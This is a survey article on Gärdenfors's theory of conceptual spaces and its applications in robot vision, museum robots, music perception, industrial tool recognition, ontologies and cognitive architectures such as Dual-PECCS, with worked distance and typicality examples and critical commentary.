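# Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces in artificial intelligence, robotics and knowledge representation

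## What a conceptual space is and why Gärdenfors offered it to AI

A conceptual space is a geometric model of knowledge. Points in it represent things, regions represent concepts, and the distance between two points represents how different the two things are. Its axes, called quality dimensions, are the ways in which people or machines can compare things, such as hue, weight, pitch and sweetness. Peter Gärdenfors, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at Lund University in Sweden, developed the theory in papers from about 1990 onwards and in his book *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). He meant it partly as an account of how people and animals think, but he saw its main use in building artificial systems that solve cognitive tasks. Researchers have since built conceptual spaces into robots that describe what their cameras pick up and into programs that combine logical knowledge with judgments of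 typicality.

### The gap between symbols and networks

When Gärdenfors began working on conceptual spaces, AI had two main ways of representing information. In the symbolic approach, a program stores sentences in a formal language, usually first-order logic, and applies rules to derive new ones. In the connectionist approach, a network of simple artificial neurons adjusts the strength of its connections until it responds correctly to inputs.

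In *Symbolic, Conceptual and Subconceptual Representations*, Gärdenfors argued that a symbolic system needs someone to supply its predicates, the basic terms such as "red" or "raven", in advance. A logical system can combine these predicates, but it cannot form new ones or change the meaning of old ones after new experience. Its rules also operate only on the shapes of the symbols, so nothing in the system connects the string "red" to red things. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem. Symbols also don't capture similarity. Nothing in the formulas "x is orange", "x is yellow" and "x is blue" shows that orange is closer to yellow than to blue.

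Gärdenfors also raised the frame problem, a long-standing difficulty in AI planning. A program that reasons in sentences must state everything that an action leaves unchanged, and the number of such statements quickly becomes unmanageable. He suspected that the problem arose partly from not separating different kinds of information. If position and colour are represented in separate domains, a program can move a cup without having to state that its colour stays the same. He suggested this only as a direction in which to look for a solution.

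Networks learn categories from examples and tolerate noise, but even when a trained network sorts its inputs correctly, nobody may be able to describe what its internal activity represents. Gärdenfors also complained that networks need a great deal of training to learn similarities, and that engineers speed this up by building in facts about the relevant domains, which amounts to adding the missing level by hand. His complaint about slow learning concerned the networks of the day, but the difficulty of describing what a network represents does not depend on how fast it learns.

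Gärdenfors proposed keeping both approaches and adding a third between them. At the subsymbolic level (he wrote "subconceptual"), information consists of sensor readings or network activations, which have very many dimensions and much redundancy. At the conceptual level, the same information is represented in a space with few dimensions, and the typical computation is vector arithmetic. At the symbolic level, words and formulas name regions of that space. *Three Levels of Inductive Inference* (Gärdenfors 1992) compares what an observation is at each level. The sentence "x is red" picks out one of a language's few colour categories, while a point in colour space records the particular shade. The subsymbolic level has only the raw input from the receptors.

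Gärdenfors argued that the middle, conceptual level is necessary to explain how symbols arise from networks. Receptors deliver too much information, with too little order, for words to refer to it directly. Something must first reduce the input to a handful of dimensions, and words then refer to regions in those dimensions. He considered the objection that a further level is unnecessary because some networks, such as the self-organising maps of the Finnish engineer Teuvo Kohonen, already arrange their inputs along a few dimensions. He replied that describing such a network in terms of those dimensions is already describing it at the conceptual level. The three levels are perspectives on a single system, in which activity spreads quickly through the network while concepts and symbols emerge as its slow features.

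This makes the claim weaker than it first sounds, because the middle level is necessary to the explanation, but a network might do its job without anyone having built a space into it. Gärdenfors also wrote flatly that conceptual spaces will solve the grounding problem, which seems too strong. "Red" gets its meaning from a region, and the region gets its meaning from its dimensions, but this leaves open where the dimensions come from.

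### Building a space

The dimensions of a conceptual space can have different shapes. Weight is a half-line that starts at zero, and hue is a circle. Describing a colour requires hue, saturation and brightness together, because nothing can have a hue without also having some brightness. Psychologists call such dimensions integral. Hue and size are separable, because one can state either and leave the other open. A domain is a set of integral dimensions that are separable from all the others, so colour is a domain of three dimensions and size, in the simplest treatment, is a domain of one. A particular shade is a point in the colour domain. An apple is a point in a larger space that also has domains for size, shape and taste.

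Bechberger and Kühnberger (2018), in *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations*, wrote out the distances that Gärdenfors had proposed. Within a domain $\delta$, distance is weighted Euclidean, the ordinary straight-line kind:

$$d_\delta(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_{i\in\delta} w_i\,|x_i-y_i|^2}$$

The weights $w_i$ are positive and add up to 1. Across domains the distances simply add, which mathematicians call a Manhattan or city-block distance, after the way one walks around blocks instead of through them:

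$$d(x,y)=\sum_{\delta} w_\delta\, d_\delta(x,y)$$

In Bechberger and Kühnberger's version the domain weights $w_\delta$ add up to the number of domains. Similarity then falls off exponentially with distance, at a rate that a constant $c>0$ controls:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(x,y)=e^{-c\,d(x,y)}$$

The choice of two different distances is based on experiments. Johannesson's *The Problem of Combining Integral and Separable Dimensions* describes it as well established in psychology that Euclidean distance normally fits judgments about integral dimensions best, and that city-block distance most often fits judgments about separable ones.

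In a made-up example, two apples have scores from 0 to 1 for hue (green at 0, red at 1), saturation, brightness and size. The first is red and fairly large, with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6. The second is yellower and smaller, with scores of 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. If hue, saturation and brightness each have weight one third within the colour domain, the colour distance is $\sqrt{(0.25+0.01+0.01)/3}=0.3$. The size distance is 0.2. If the colour and size domains each have weight 1, the total distance between the apples is 0.5, and with $c=2$ their similarity is $e^{-1}$, about 0.37.

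The weights depend on context, so the similarity between the same apples can vary. Someone packing fruit into boxes cares more about size. If they give size a weight of 1.5 and colour a weight of 0.5, the distance drops to 0.45 and the similarity rises to 0.41. For a painter with the opposite weights, the similarity is 0.33.

One more notion is needed, betweenness. A point $y$ lies between $x$ and $z$ when going through it costs nothing extra:

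$$d(x,y)+d(y,z)=d(x,z)$$

By this definition, the points between two shades in the colour domain are those on the straight line joining them. Across domains, points off the line can also count as between. An apple with the first apple's colour and the second's size is 0.2 from the first and 0.3 from the second. These distances add up to 0.5, the distance between the two apples, so it counts as between them despite being off the line. Critics of the theory later based one of their main objections on this feature of the Manhattan distance.

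### Properties, concepts and prototypes

A region is convex if it contains every point that lies between any two of its points. Gärdenfors used convexity to distinguish arbitrary collections of points from properties that a mind would naturally form. His Criterion P defines a natural property as a convex region of some domain. For example, if two shades both count as red, so does every shade between them.

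Gärdenfors's standard evidence comes from colour words. Languages divide the colour circle in different ways, but in *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation* (2004) he conjectured that they all divide it into convex pieces. He found strong support in Brent Berlin and Paul Kay's linguistic survey, though he noted that it covers only basic colour terms. His other example is vowels, which phoneticians can identify fairly well from the frequencies of their first two formants (bands of higher frequency that sound along with the basic pitch). Grant Fairbanks and Patti Grubb had plotted American vowels in these two dimensions in 1961, and the samples that listeners recognised formed convex patches. Both examples come from perception, where psychologists already knew the dimensions.

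"Red" and "sweet" each belong to one domain, while "apple" spans several. Bechberger and Kühnberger, following the 2000 book, define a natural concept as a set of convex regions in several domains, together with a salience weight for each domain and information about how the regions correlate. "Apple" would have a region for colour, one for shape, one for taste and so on. The salience weights record how much each domain matters to the concept, and the correlations record facts such as that ripeness and colour vary together in fruit. Gärdenfors did not give a concrete way to represent the correlations, and that gap became a starting point for later formal work.

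The geometry also accounts for a well-known finding about human categories. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her collaborators had shown that people judge some members of a category to be better examples than others, such as robins being more typical birds than penguins. Under a strict logical definition, both are equally birds, but a convex region has a middle and an edge, and the prototype is the point in the middle. No real bird has to match the prototype, which may even leave some coordinates unspecified. For example, the typical bird has a shape, but presumably no particular age.

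One can also start from the prototypes, with one point in the space for each category, and assign every other point to the nearest prototype. On the hue scale for apples, with typical green at 0.1, yellow at 0.5 and red at 0.9, the boundaries fall halfway, at 0.3 and 0.7, and an apple at 0.65 counts as yellow. In more dimensions the same rule divides the space into cells, a pattern known as a Voronoi diagram. With Euclidean distance every cell is convex. The points nearer to prototype $p$ than to prototype $q$ lie on one side of a flat boundary midway between the two, and each side of such a boundary is convex. The cell of $p$ is the overlap of these sides for all the other prototypes, and an overlap of convex sets is convex. With Manhattan distance the boundaries can bend, so the cells may not be convex.

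A machine can store categories this way with little memory, because it needs only one point per category and a distance rule. It can learn a new category from a few examples by placing a point in the middle of them.

### Green emeralds and the choice of dimensions

Gärdenfors's first argument for using conceptual spaces in AI concerned induction, the step from observed cases to a general rule. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the predicate "grue" to show how hard that step is to formalise. In one common version, a thing is grue if it is green before the year 2000 and blue afterwards. Every green emerald examined before 2000 therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. People draw the first conclusion, not the second, and logic alone doesn't explain why.

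In his 1992 paper Gärdenfors argued that AI programs for induction inherit this difficulty. His example, from a textbook by Michael Genesereth and Nils Nilsson, is a program that has to work out which class of playing cards someone has in mind. It receives cards that belong and cards that do not, and it discards every rule that conflicts with them. But the programmer has already done much of the inductive work by telling the program which predicates it may use, such as "face" and "red", and leaving out others, such as "bent".

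His alternative, from a 1990 paper on induction and AI, was to allow only convex properties in inductive inferences. Copies of the colour circle stacked along a time axis form a tube. "Green" is a wedge running the whole length of the tube, while "grue" follows the green wedge up to 2000 and then switches to the blue one. One grue thing might be green in 1999 and another blue in 2019. A quarter of the way from the first to the second, in 2004, the colour is still green. A green thing in 2004 is not grue, so grue is not convex and the rule excludes it. Gärdenfors proposed convexity as a necessary condition for a natural property, but perhaps not a sufficient one.

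The argument has a weakness, which Gärdenfors conceded in passing. If someone builds the colour circle from grue-like colours, grue is convex in the resulting space and green is not. Täljedal, in *Conceptual Space and Projectibility*, concluded that the choice of dimensions excludes grue and that convexity adds nothing. He appears to be right about grue. The convexity criterion excludes it only if one has already chosen the ordinary dimensions of colour, and the reason for choosing them is that human perception happens to supply them. Scholz (2024), in *Conceptual Spaces*, adds that the criterion may describe which predicates people generalise with, but offers no justification for generalising with them except that this has worked.

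Both the grounding of symbols and the account of induction therefore depend on having the right dimensions. In the 2004 paper Gärdenfors described several origins for these dimensions. Some are innate or nearly so, like those of colour and ordinary space. Others are learned in childhood. Small children confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass, and they represent the two separately only from about the age of five. Some dimensions vary between cultures, such as time, which some cultures conceive as a circle. Science adds dimensions that the senses do not provide, as when Newton distinguished mass from weight. A robot's designer starts with physically measured quantities, such as brightness, the delay of a radar echo or the pressure on a gripper, and these need not match the dimensions in which people perceive. Gärdenfors wrote that the main obstacle to applications was ignorance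 of the relevant dimensions. Hardly any were known outside perception, and even for shape the understanding was "very sketchy".

### The 2015 volume

In *Applications of Conceptual Spaces*, Zenker and Gärdenfors (2015) aim to survey applications of the theory and argue for geometric knowledge representation across disciplines. The book grew out of a conference in Lund in May 2012, and their *Editors' Introduction* (2015) explains the theory to newcomers without technicalities.

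Gärdenfors and Zenker arranged the fourteen chapters in four parts. The first is the introduction, and the second covers the meanings of words, including how speakers who start from different concepts negotiate a shared one. The third, on computing, covers how spaces are constructed and how they relate to ontologies (formal lists of the kinds of things in a field). The fourth covers philosophical questions about knowledge, identity and how scientific theories change. The contributors came from philosophy, cognitive science, linguistics, robotics, computer science and geography. Their subjects include the vocabulary of wine reviews, the Dutch words for shirts, and simulated populations of agents that evolve a common language. Janet Aisbett, John Rickard and Greg Gibbon connected conceptual spaces with fuzzy sets, in which membership comes in degrees. Antonio Chella contributed a design for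 a system that perceives music, with pitch and time as its basic dimensions. He adapted it from a computer vision architecture he had built with two colleagues.

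## Robot vision: the architecture of Chella, Frixione and Gaglio

In the 1990s Antonio Chella and Salvatore Gaglio of the University of Palermo, working with Marcello Frixione, began to use a conceptual space as the middle layer of a robot's vision system. Gärdenfors considered the dimensions of shape poorly understood. The Palermo group took its shape dimensions from computer graphics, where programmers already described simple solids with a few numbers.

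Chella, Frixione and Gaglio (1997) described their architecture in *A cognitive architecture for artificial vision* and tested it in an experimental implementation. It has Gärdenfors's three levels, though they call the symbolic level "linguistic". Expectations guide a focus of attention around the scene, and this focus links the conceptual level to the linguistic one. In *An architecture for autonomous agents exploiting conceptual representations* (1998), they applied the same idea to a robot that had to build a description of its surroundings.

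### From pixels to eleven numbers

In *Conceptual Spaces for Computer Vision Representations* (2001), Chella, Frixione and Gaglio describe a system in which low-level algorithms extract edges, contours and textures from the camera's grid of pixels. Further processing recovers simple three-dimensional shapes, which become points in the conceptual space. This intermediate description should at least stay the same when the lighting or the viewpoint changes. High-level algorithms then classify the points and record the results in a knowledge base as logical formulas. A constant names a particular object, a one-place predicate such as "box" names a kind, and predicates with more places name relations.

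The authors call a point in this space a knoxel, by analogy with "pixel". Each knoxel represents a superquadric, a member of a family of solids that includes spheres and close approximations to boxes and cylinders. This equation gives the surface of a superquadric:

$$f(\eta,\omega)=\begin{pmatrix}a_x\cos^{\varepsilon_1}\!\eta\,\cos^{\varepsilon_2}\!\omega\\ a_y\cos^{\varepsilon_1}\!\eta\,\sin^{\varepsilon_2}\!\omega\\ a_z\sin^{\varepsilon_1}\!\eta\end{pmatrix}$$

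The angles $\eta$ and $\omega$ locate a point on the surface, much as latitude and longitude do on a globe. The three axis lengths $a_x$, $a_y$ and $a_z$ set the size in each direction. The two exponents, which Chella, Frixione and Gaglio call form factors, set how square or round the solid is. $\varepsilon_1$ controls the vertical profile and $\varepsilon_2$ the horizontal cross-section. If both exponents are 1 and the axes are equal, the solid is a sphere. If both are close to 0, it is a box, and if only $\varepsilon_1$ is close to 0, it is a cylinder. Values well above 1 give pointed shapes.

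These five numbers describe the shape. Three coordinates for the centre and three angles for the orientation describe where the solid is and how it is turned, which makes eleven numbers in all:

$$k=(a_x,a_y,a_z,\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2,p_x,p_y,p_z,\varphi,\vartheta,\psi)$$

If a matchbox is moved from a table to the floor, its first five numbers stay the same and some of the other six change. Chella, Frixione and Gaglio pointed to existing methods for getting superquadrics from an image, and some of these methods work even when one object partly hides another.

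### The distance between two knoxels

The authors first define the distance between two knoxels as the ordinary Euclidean distance over all eleven numbers. They then split it into a shape part and a displacement part (position and orientation together), each with its own weight:

$$d(k,k')=w_s\,\lVert k_{\text{shape}}-k'_{\text{shape}}\rVert+w_d\,\lVert k_{\text{disp}}-k'_{\text{disp}}\rVert$$

Suppose two objects differ by 5 in shape and by 10 in displacement. The distance between them is 6 with weights of 1 for shape and 0.1 for displacement, and 10.5 with the weights swapped. A robot looking for another object of the same kind would use the first setting, and one tracking where objects are would use the second. The formula has the same form as Gärdenfors's combined distance, with shape and displacement as the two domains.

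Within each part, however, the formula adds different kinds of quantity. For example, suppose a small box has all three axis lengths at 10 centimetres and both form factors at 0.2. A larger box has the same form factors but axis lengths of 20 centimetres, and a ball is the same size as the small box. The shape difference is $\sqrt{3\cdot 10^2}$, about 17.3, between the two boxes, and $\sqrt{2\cdot 0.8^2}$, about 1.1, between the small box and the ball. The small box therefore counts as far more similar to the ball than to the larger box. If lengths are measured in metres, the difference between the boxes shrinks to 0.17 and the ranking reverses. The weights $w_s$ and $w_d$ can't correct this, because size and form are in the same part.

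Angles also cause problems. Orientations of 1 degree and 359 degrees are 2 degrees apart, but subtracting one from the other gives 358. Turning a ball changes its three angles but makes no visible difference. Gärdenfors had avoided the first problem for hue by making that dimension a circle, and a designer could do the same for each angle. Chella and colleagues did not discuss these cases, but they listed the choice of dimensions and of "suitable metric measures" among the open problems of their approach.

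### Are "box" and "cylinder" convex?

Chella, Frixione and Gaglio wanted their space to satisfy Criterion P, Gärdenfors's rule that natural properties are convex regions. Their evidence was that a single-layer perceptron, a simple neural network that can only draw flat boundaries, could separate boxes, cylinders and spheres "in practical cases". They cited their own earlier work for this and gave no error rates. They concluded that the sets are linearly separable and therefore convex.

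This doesn't follow, because a flat boundary can separate a crescent from a distant dot even though the crescent is not convex. The regions that the perceptron marks out are convex, but they would be convex whatever the data, because flat boundaries can enclose only convex regions. The inference would be valid if the three concepts together filled the whole space, since each concept would then coincide with the region inside its boundaries. But most superquadrics are not boxes, cylinders or spheres.

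One can instead use the equation to check whether the concepts are convex. Spheres pass this test because the average of two spheres has equal axes and form factors of 1, which makes it a sphere too. The set of all knoxels that describe boxes is not convex, because a box with a square base has two descriptions. In the first, $\varepsilon_2$ is close to 0. In the second, $\varepsilon_2$ is 2, which makes the cross-section a diamond, and the whole solid is turned by 45 degrees so that the diamond becomes the original square. Halfway between these two knoxels, $\varepsilon_2$ is about 1 and the cross-section is a circle, so the midpoint is a cylinder.

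A designer can rule out the second description by forbidding form factors above 1, and "box" then probably is convex. So the paper's conclusion may be right for the space as it was used. But the convexity of "box" depends on how the designer chose to describe shapes, much as the convexity of "green" depends on the choice of colour dimensions.

### Finding a hammer

The system represents a composite object as the set of its parts. A hammer, for example, is represented as two knoxels, one for the handle and one for the head, because it is not a single superquadric.

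To recognise an object made of several parts, the system moves a focus of attention from point to point through the conceptual space. Suppose the knowledge base describes a hammer as having a handle and a head, and the system has found a long, thin cylinder. The cylinder could be a handle, so the system hypothesises that a hammer is present and searches the region of the space where the head should be. If it finds a matching knoxel there, it has enough evidence to add "there is a hammer" to its description of the scene. Chella, Frixione and Gaglio call this the linguistic mode, because stored symbolic descriptions drive the search.

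In the associative mode, learned expectations guide the system's attention. After several scenes in which a hammer lay near a box, the system also looks for a box when it sees a hammer, although the definition of a hammer doesn't mention boxes.

The 1997 system implemented both modes in a Hopfield network with time delays. An ordinary Hopfield network stores patterns as stable states and, when started from an incomplete pattern, settles into the most similar stored one. Delayed connections add input that depends on the network's earlier state and moves it from one stored pattern to the next, so the network can run through a sequence such as handle, then head.

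Chella later explained the reason for this design in a paper on music in Lieto and Cruciani's *Proceedings AIC 2013*. A system with limited resources cannot analyse everything it perceives, and most of the true statements it could make about a scene are useless. Attention selects the statements worth adding to the knowledge base.

It is less clear how the concept "hammer" stores the relation between its parts. The 2001 paper describes the concept as a pair of sets, one of handles and one of heads. Taken literally, this would count a handle at one end of a room and a head at the other as a hammer. A later paper by Chella and Gaglio describes it as a set of pairs, each made up of the handle and head of one hammer. This version keeps the relation, since both knoxels contain positions and angles, but someone still has to specify which pairs belong to the set.

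### Comparison with other vision methods

Standard image classifiers of the time also represented an object as a point in a space with a distance measure, called the feature space. Chella and colleagues acknowledged the similarity and named two differences. First, engineers usually chose features that stayed close to the image and helped to tell classes apart, whereas the dimensions of the conceptual space were meant to support a rich symbolic description. Second, feature spaces treated each object as an unanalysed whole, while a set of knoxels represents its parts. The second difference is more substantial, but it doesn't apply to a single solid, for which the two kinds of space differ only in which features the designer picks.

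That treatment has a precedent in the psychologist Irving Biederman's recognition by components, in which a graph links simple solids by explicit relations such as "on top of". In the conceptual space the relations are implicit in the coordinates, and the distance function also measures how similar two shapes are, which the graphs did not readily do. Chella, Frixione and Gaglio's third comparison was with Shimon Edelman's Chorus of Prototypes, which describes a new object only by its distances from a set of stored objects. It also measures similarity, but its coordinates have no meaning of their own and it does not represent an object's parts.

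### Motion, actions and museum robots

A static conceptual space cannot distinguish a rolling ball from a resting one. In *Understanding dynamic scenes*, Chella, Frixione and Gaglio (2000) extended the architecture to scenes with moving and interacting people. A knoxel in the extended space represents a shape together with its simple motion, on the assumption that people perceive such a motion as a whole rather than as a series of still frames. In *Conceptual Spaces and Robotic Emotions*, Chella describes the dimensions added for the ball as speed and acceleration.

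Chella and Gaglio (2009), in *In Search of Computational Correlates of Artificial Qualia*, give a more general construction. They treat each of the eleven parameters as a function of time, such as $a_x(t)$, and use a Fourier transform to break it down into waves of different frequencies. Each wave component becomes an axis. For a shape at rest, the components that describe change are zero, so the static space is a special case. The drawback is a larger space, which grows from eleven axes to 44 if each parameter has four components, as in their schematic drawing.

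Several simultaneous motions form a situation, such as a robot approaching an obstacle. An action is a change from one situation to another in which some knoxels suddenly change place. The knowledge base describes the action "avoid" by its precondition, a blocked path, and its effect, a free path. A mark on each knoxel shows whether the robot perceives the thing or only imagines it, so the robot can represent goals and dangers in the same space as its surroundings.

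The group used versions of this architecture on several machines. In *Conceptual representations of actions for autonomous robots*, Chella, Gaglio and Pirrone (2001) used neural networks to map symbols for actions to the conceptual level and ran experiments on a wheeled robot. In *Anchoring symbols to conceptual spaces*, Chella, Frixione and Gaglio (2003) used visual data to monitor a robotic finger.

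CiceRobot, which gave guided tours of the Archaeological Museum in Agrigento, used the conceptual space to work out where it was. In Chella and Gaglio's description, the program first generates many hypotheses about the robot's position. For each one, it projects the knoxels into a flat image of what the camera should show from there. It compares the vertical edges in that image with those in the real camera image, keeps the positions that match best and repeats the process. Once a match succeeds, the knowledge base receives statements such as that the path is free, an armchair is in front and a column is on the left.

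Chella and Gaglio call the matched image the robot's "artificial quale", after the philosophers' term for the felt quality of an experience. They say they use the term somewhat metaphorically and take no position on whether the robot experiences anything. Later they propose that the matching process "constitutes the phenomenal experience of the robot", which by their own definition can only mean that it plays a corresponding role. They also say that such a robot performs complex tasks better than a purely reactive one, but give no measurements. They admit that the computation could run in real time only for simple scenes with a few slow-moving objects.

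Chella's work on emotions concerned another guide robot, in a museum of electrical equipment at the University of Palermo. He drew a "prominence circle" around each knoxel, whose radius shows how much the object matters to the robot at that moment. A neural network learns to adjust the radius according to the robot's current motivations. For example, a ball causes "pleasure" and its circle grows if the robot is searching for smooth objects, but it causes "frustration" and the circle shrinks if the robot is searching for square ones. The robot can also simulate actions in advance. When people block the way to an exhibit and no simulated detour succeeds, the exhibit's circle shrinks. Gärdenfors's salience weights apply to whole domains, so the circles add a measure of importance for individual points. Chella describes how they work but not whether they improved the tours.

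### Music

Chella later applied the architecture to music by changing the dimensions of the conceptual space. In his 2013 paper, a knoxel represents a tone by the strengths of its partials, the component frequencies that determine its pitch and timbre. A chord is a set of knoxels, as a hammer is in the vision system, and a change of chord moves some knoxels and leaves others in place. As in vision, attention works through expectations. In the key of C major, for example, a D minor chord produces the expectation of G and then C, a common progression in jazz. For the perception of phrases, each knoxel represents a whole phrase.

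In the 2015 volume, *A cognitive architecture for music perception exploiting conceptual spaces* (Chella 2015) bases the space for tones and intervals on how dissonant the tones are. The architecture transferred easily from vision to music, which supports Chella's view that its middle layer is not specific to vision. But the 2013 design left two hard problems to future work: picking out individual tones and phrases from the sound signal, and representing metre. The first corresponds to recovering superquadrics from an image. In both music and vision, the conceptual space becomes useful only after another program has found the objects.

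### A factory robot at Airbus

In *Inherently Interpretable Knowledge Representation for a Trustworthy Artificially Intelligent Agent* (2022), Galetić and Nottle of Airbus applied conceptual spaces to industry. Robots may come to share Airbus's factory floor with people, and safety inspectors need to know why a robot classified a tool as it did. Specialised tools also appear in too few photographs to train an ordinary image classifier well.

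Their dimensions include colour, texture, shape and size, together with what a tool is for. For each concept $C$ and dimension $i$, a number $\mu_i$ between 0 and 1 records how typical the object is in that respect, and a weight $w_i$ records how much the respect matters. The overall typicality is

$$R_C=\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}\,\mu_i^2}$$

and the program chooses the concept with the highest value.

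The paper's example is a tool that looks like a drill but is used for riveting. With made-up numbers, its typicality as a drill might be 0.9 for size, 0.9 for shape and 0 for use, and as a riveter 0.4, 0.4 and 1. If the weights are equal, "drill" scores 0.73 and "riveter" 0.66. If use counts double, "riveter" scores 0.76 and "drill" 0.64. The program can report the reason for its choice in terms of these dimensions because each has a name that people understand.

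Galetić and Nottle tested this in a simulated environment, first with coloured balls and cubes and then with tools such as hammers and screwdrivers. The system learned its concepts from property values that the simulator supplied, and Galetić and Nottle set the weights themselves. Information about use came from ConceptNet, a crowdsourced database of everyday knowledge. ConceptNet lists what drills are for, but a robot still needs another way to learn how people use an unfamiliar tool, and they suggested recognising the task from video. For validation, they consulted the people responsible for the company's AI and robotics plans, who found the approach compatible with their vision of future factories. Galetić and Nottle reported no figures for classification accuracy.

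## Ontologies and cognitive architectures: Lieto's Dual-PECCS

The Airbus program scores how typical an object is of a concept. Ontologies, the formal lists of kinds, don't include such scores. People usually write them in a logical language such as OWL, the standard one for the web. If an OWL ontology states that penguins are birds and that birds are animals, a program can deduce that penguins are animals. But OWL can't express that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Adding the rule "birds fly" doesn't help, because a strict rule would imply that every penguin flies.

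Logicians have extended these languages with typicality and degrees of truth. In *Dual PECCS*, Lieto, Radicioni and Rho (2016) judged that reasoning about typicality this way still took too much computation for practical use. They left the ontology unchanged and represented typicality in a conceptual space alongside it.

### Conceptual spaces for the Semantic Web

The Semantic Web is a project to publish data together with ontologies, so that programs can combine information from different sites. In *How to make the Semantic Web more semantic* (2004), Gärdenfors argued that the project relied too heavily on symbols and deduction, and proposed using conceptual spaces to add similarity. Raubal and Adams also complained that the Semantic Web lacked "cognitive plausibility", because people judge similarity and combine concepts in ways that its tools did not support. The *Conceptual Space Markup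 Language (CSML)* is a file format for publishing and sharing conceptual spaces.

Stefan Dietze and John Domingue of the Open University worked on a more practical problem. Organisations describe their web services in different vocabularies, and a program searching for a service has to match those vocabularies. In *Enriching Service Semantics through Conceptual Vector Spaces*, they pointed out that the usual methods assumed either that everyone used the same vocabulary or that someone had already written out which terms correspond. They proposed grounding the terms in a vector space and comparing them by distance, an approach they also pursued in *Towards Ontology Interoperability through Conceptual Groundings* (2008). If one travel site offers "budget" rooms and another "economy" rooms, a program could place both terms on a price scale and find that they are close. Dietze, Gugliotta and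 Domingue (2008) extended the idea to the situations in which people need a service. No two situations are exactly alike, so looking for the nearest described situation has an advantage over requiring an exact match.

This method still requires agreement, but on dimensions instead of words. Agreeing is easy for price but much harder for something like comfort. To address this difficulty, Simon Scheider and Werner Kuhn argued in their chapter of the 2015 volume that people should standardise the procedures they use to arrive at concepts and let the concepts differ. For instance, two mapping agencies might use different tree densities to distinguish woodland from forest. A user who can repeat both agencies' measurements can reconstruct both concepts and check how far they correspond.

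### The polka-dot zebra

Fuzzy logic looks like a simpler way to add typicality to an ontology. In fuzzy logic a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1, so "this is a bird" could get 0.95 for a robin and 0.3 for a penguin. The psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued in 1981 that this fails once concepts are combined. Lieto, Chella and Frixione (2017), in *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures*, restate their argument with a polka-dot zebra named Pina. She is a poor example of a zebra but an excellent example of a polka-dot zebra:

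$$\text{zebra}(\text{Pina})=0.2\qquad\text{polka-dot-zebra}(\text{Pina})=0.97$$

A polka-dot zebra is simply a thing that is both a zebra and polka-dotted. The most common version of fuzzy logic gives a conjunction the value of its lowest part, so Pina can score at most 0.2 as a polka-dot zebra. Other versions calculate the value differently, but they all obey

$$v(A\wedge B)\le v(A)\quad\text{and}\quad v(A\wedge B)\le v(B)$$

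and this is enough to rule out 0.97. Lieto and colleagues add that a Bayesian network, which links concepts by probabilities, has the same problem. One could reply that Pina is completely a zebra, just an unusual one. That is true, but it concedes the point that typicality is not a degree of truth and needs some other representation.

In a conceptual space, the conjunction of two concepts is the overlap of their regions, and typicality is closeness to the centre of a region. The overlap has its own centre, so a point can be near that centre and far from the centres of the two original regions. Suppose coat patterns lie on a scale from 0 (all stripes) to 1 (all dots), with the zebra region running from 0 to 0.8 and the polka-dot region from 0.6 to 1. The overlap runs from 0.6 to 0.8, so if Pina's coat is at 0.7, it is at the centre of the overlap but 0.3 from the centre of the zebra region.

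The solution assumes that the regions overlap, so the zebra region must already extend to dotted animals that hardly anyone has seen. Its centre is at 0.4, so the most typical zebra would have a mixture of stripes and dots. Defining the centre as the average of the zebras people have actually seen would put it close to 0. But there are no observed polka-dot zebras to average, so the centre of the overlap would need a different definition. Lieto and colleagues don't discuss this. They give no dimensions for the example and write only that Pina should "presumably" be very close to the centre of the overlap. Unlike the proof against fuzzy logic, the geometric alternative is a sketch that works if someone can find suitable regions and centres.

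### A common language for cognitive architectures

Lieto and colleagues concluded that logical composition and typicality belong in different components of a cognitive architecture, a general computer model of the mind's fixed mechanisms. Some architectures, such as SOAR, are symbolic. Others, such as LEABRA, are neural networks, and CLARION combines the two. Lieto and colleagues proposed conceptual spaces as a "lingua franca" through which these different kinds of representation could interact.

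Lieto and colleagues propose that a designer can interpret a neural network's units geometrically. In a radial basis function network, each unit responds most strongly to inputs near a particular point, which the designer can read as a prototype. The hidden layers of deep networks are much harder to interpret this way, and for them they offer conceptual spaces as a style of design.

They also want to include diagrams and mental images. If A, B and C sit around a small table, B can be to the right of A and C to the right of B without C being to the right of A. Stating this in logic takes many detailed axioms, but a program with a spatial model can check the positions. An object that changes over time corresponds to a path through the conceptual space, and a program can extend the path to guess where a hidden object will reappear.

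Conceptual spaces are therefore a convenient common format, but not a necessary one. Lieto and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that ACT-R, an architecture based on psychological experiments, already handles limited forms of composition when combined with neural mechanisms, which play a role equivalent to that of conceptual spaces. They see diagrams as the main remaining advantage of conceptual spaces.

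In *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind*, Chella, Frixione and Lieto (2017) identify two more specific weaknesses of existing architectures. Their knowledge bases are small and purpose-built, and they contain mostly definitions and little information about what is typical. ACT-R can categorise by prototypes or by exemplars (remembered instances), but the programmer has to choose which. Dual-PECCS was an attempt to make that choice automatic.

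### How Dual-PECCS categorises

Antonio Lieto, Daniele Radicioni and Valentina Rho built Dual-PECCS (Dual Prototypes and Exemplars-based Conceptual Categorization System) at the University of Turin. A user enters a short description, such as "the animal that eats bananas", and the program names the concept it describes.

Experiments by Barbara Malt and others suggested that people use both prototypes and exemplars, which psychologists had long treated as rival accounts of concepts. The philosopher Jesse Prinz had introduced the word "proxytype" for a stored representation, mainly a prototype, that a person brings into working memory to stand for a category. Lieto extended the idea to "heterogeneous proxytypes", in which memory holds several kinds of representation for each concept and a task activates only the relevant one.

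For "tiger", Dual-PECCS has a prototype with yellow fur, stripes and a tail, and exemplars such as the white tiger and the Siberian tiger. The prototype and the exemplars are all points in a conceptual space. The ontology separately records that tigers are mammals and carnivores. An identifier from WordNet, a large database of English word meanings, links the prototype, the exemplars and the ontology entry. "Exemplar" has a loose sense here, since white and Siberian tigers are kinds of tiger rather than remembered animals.

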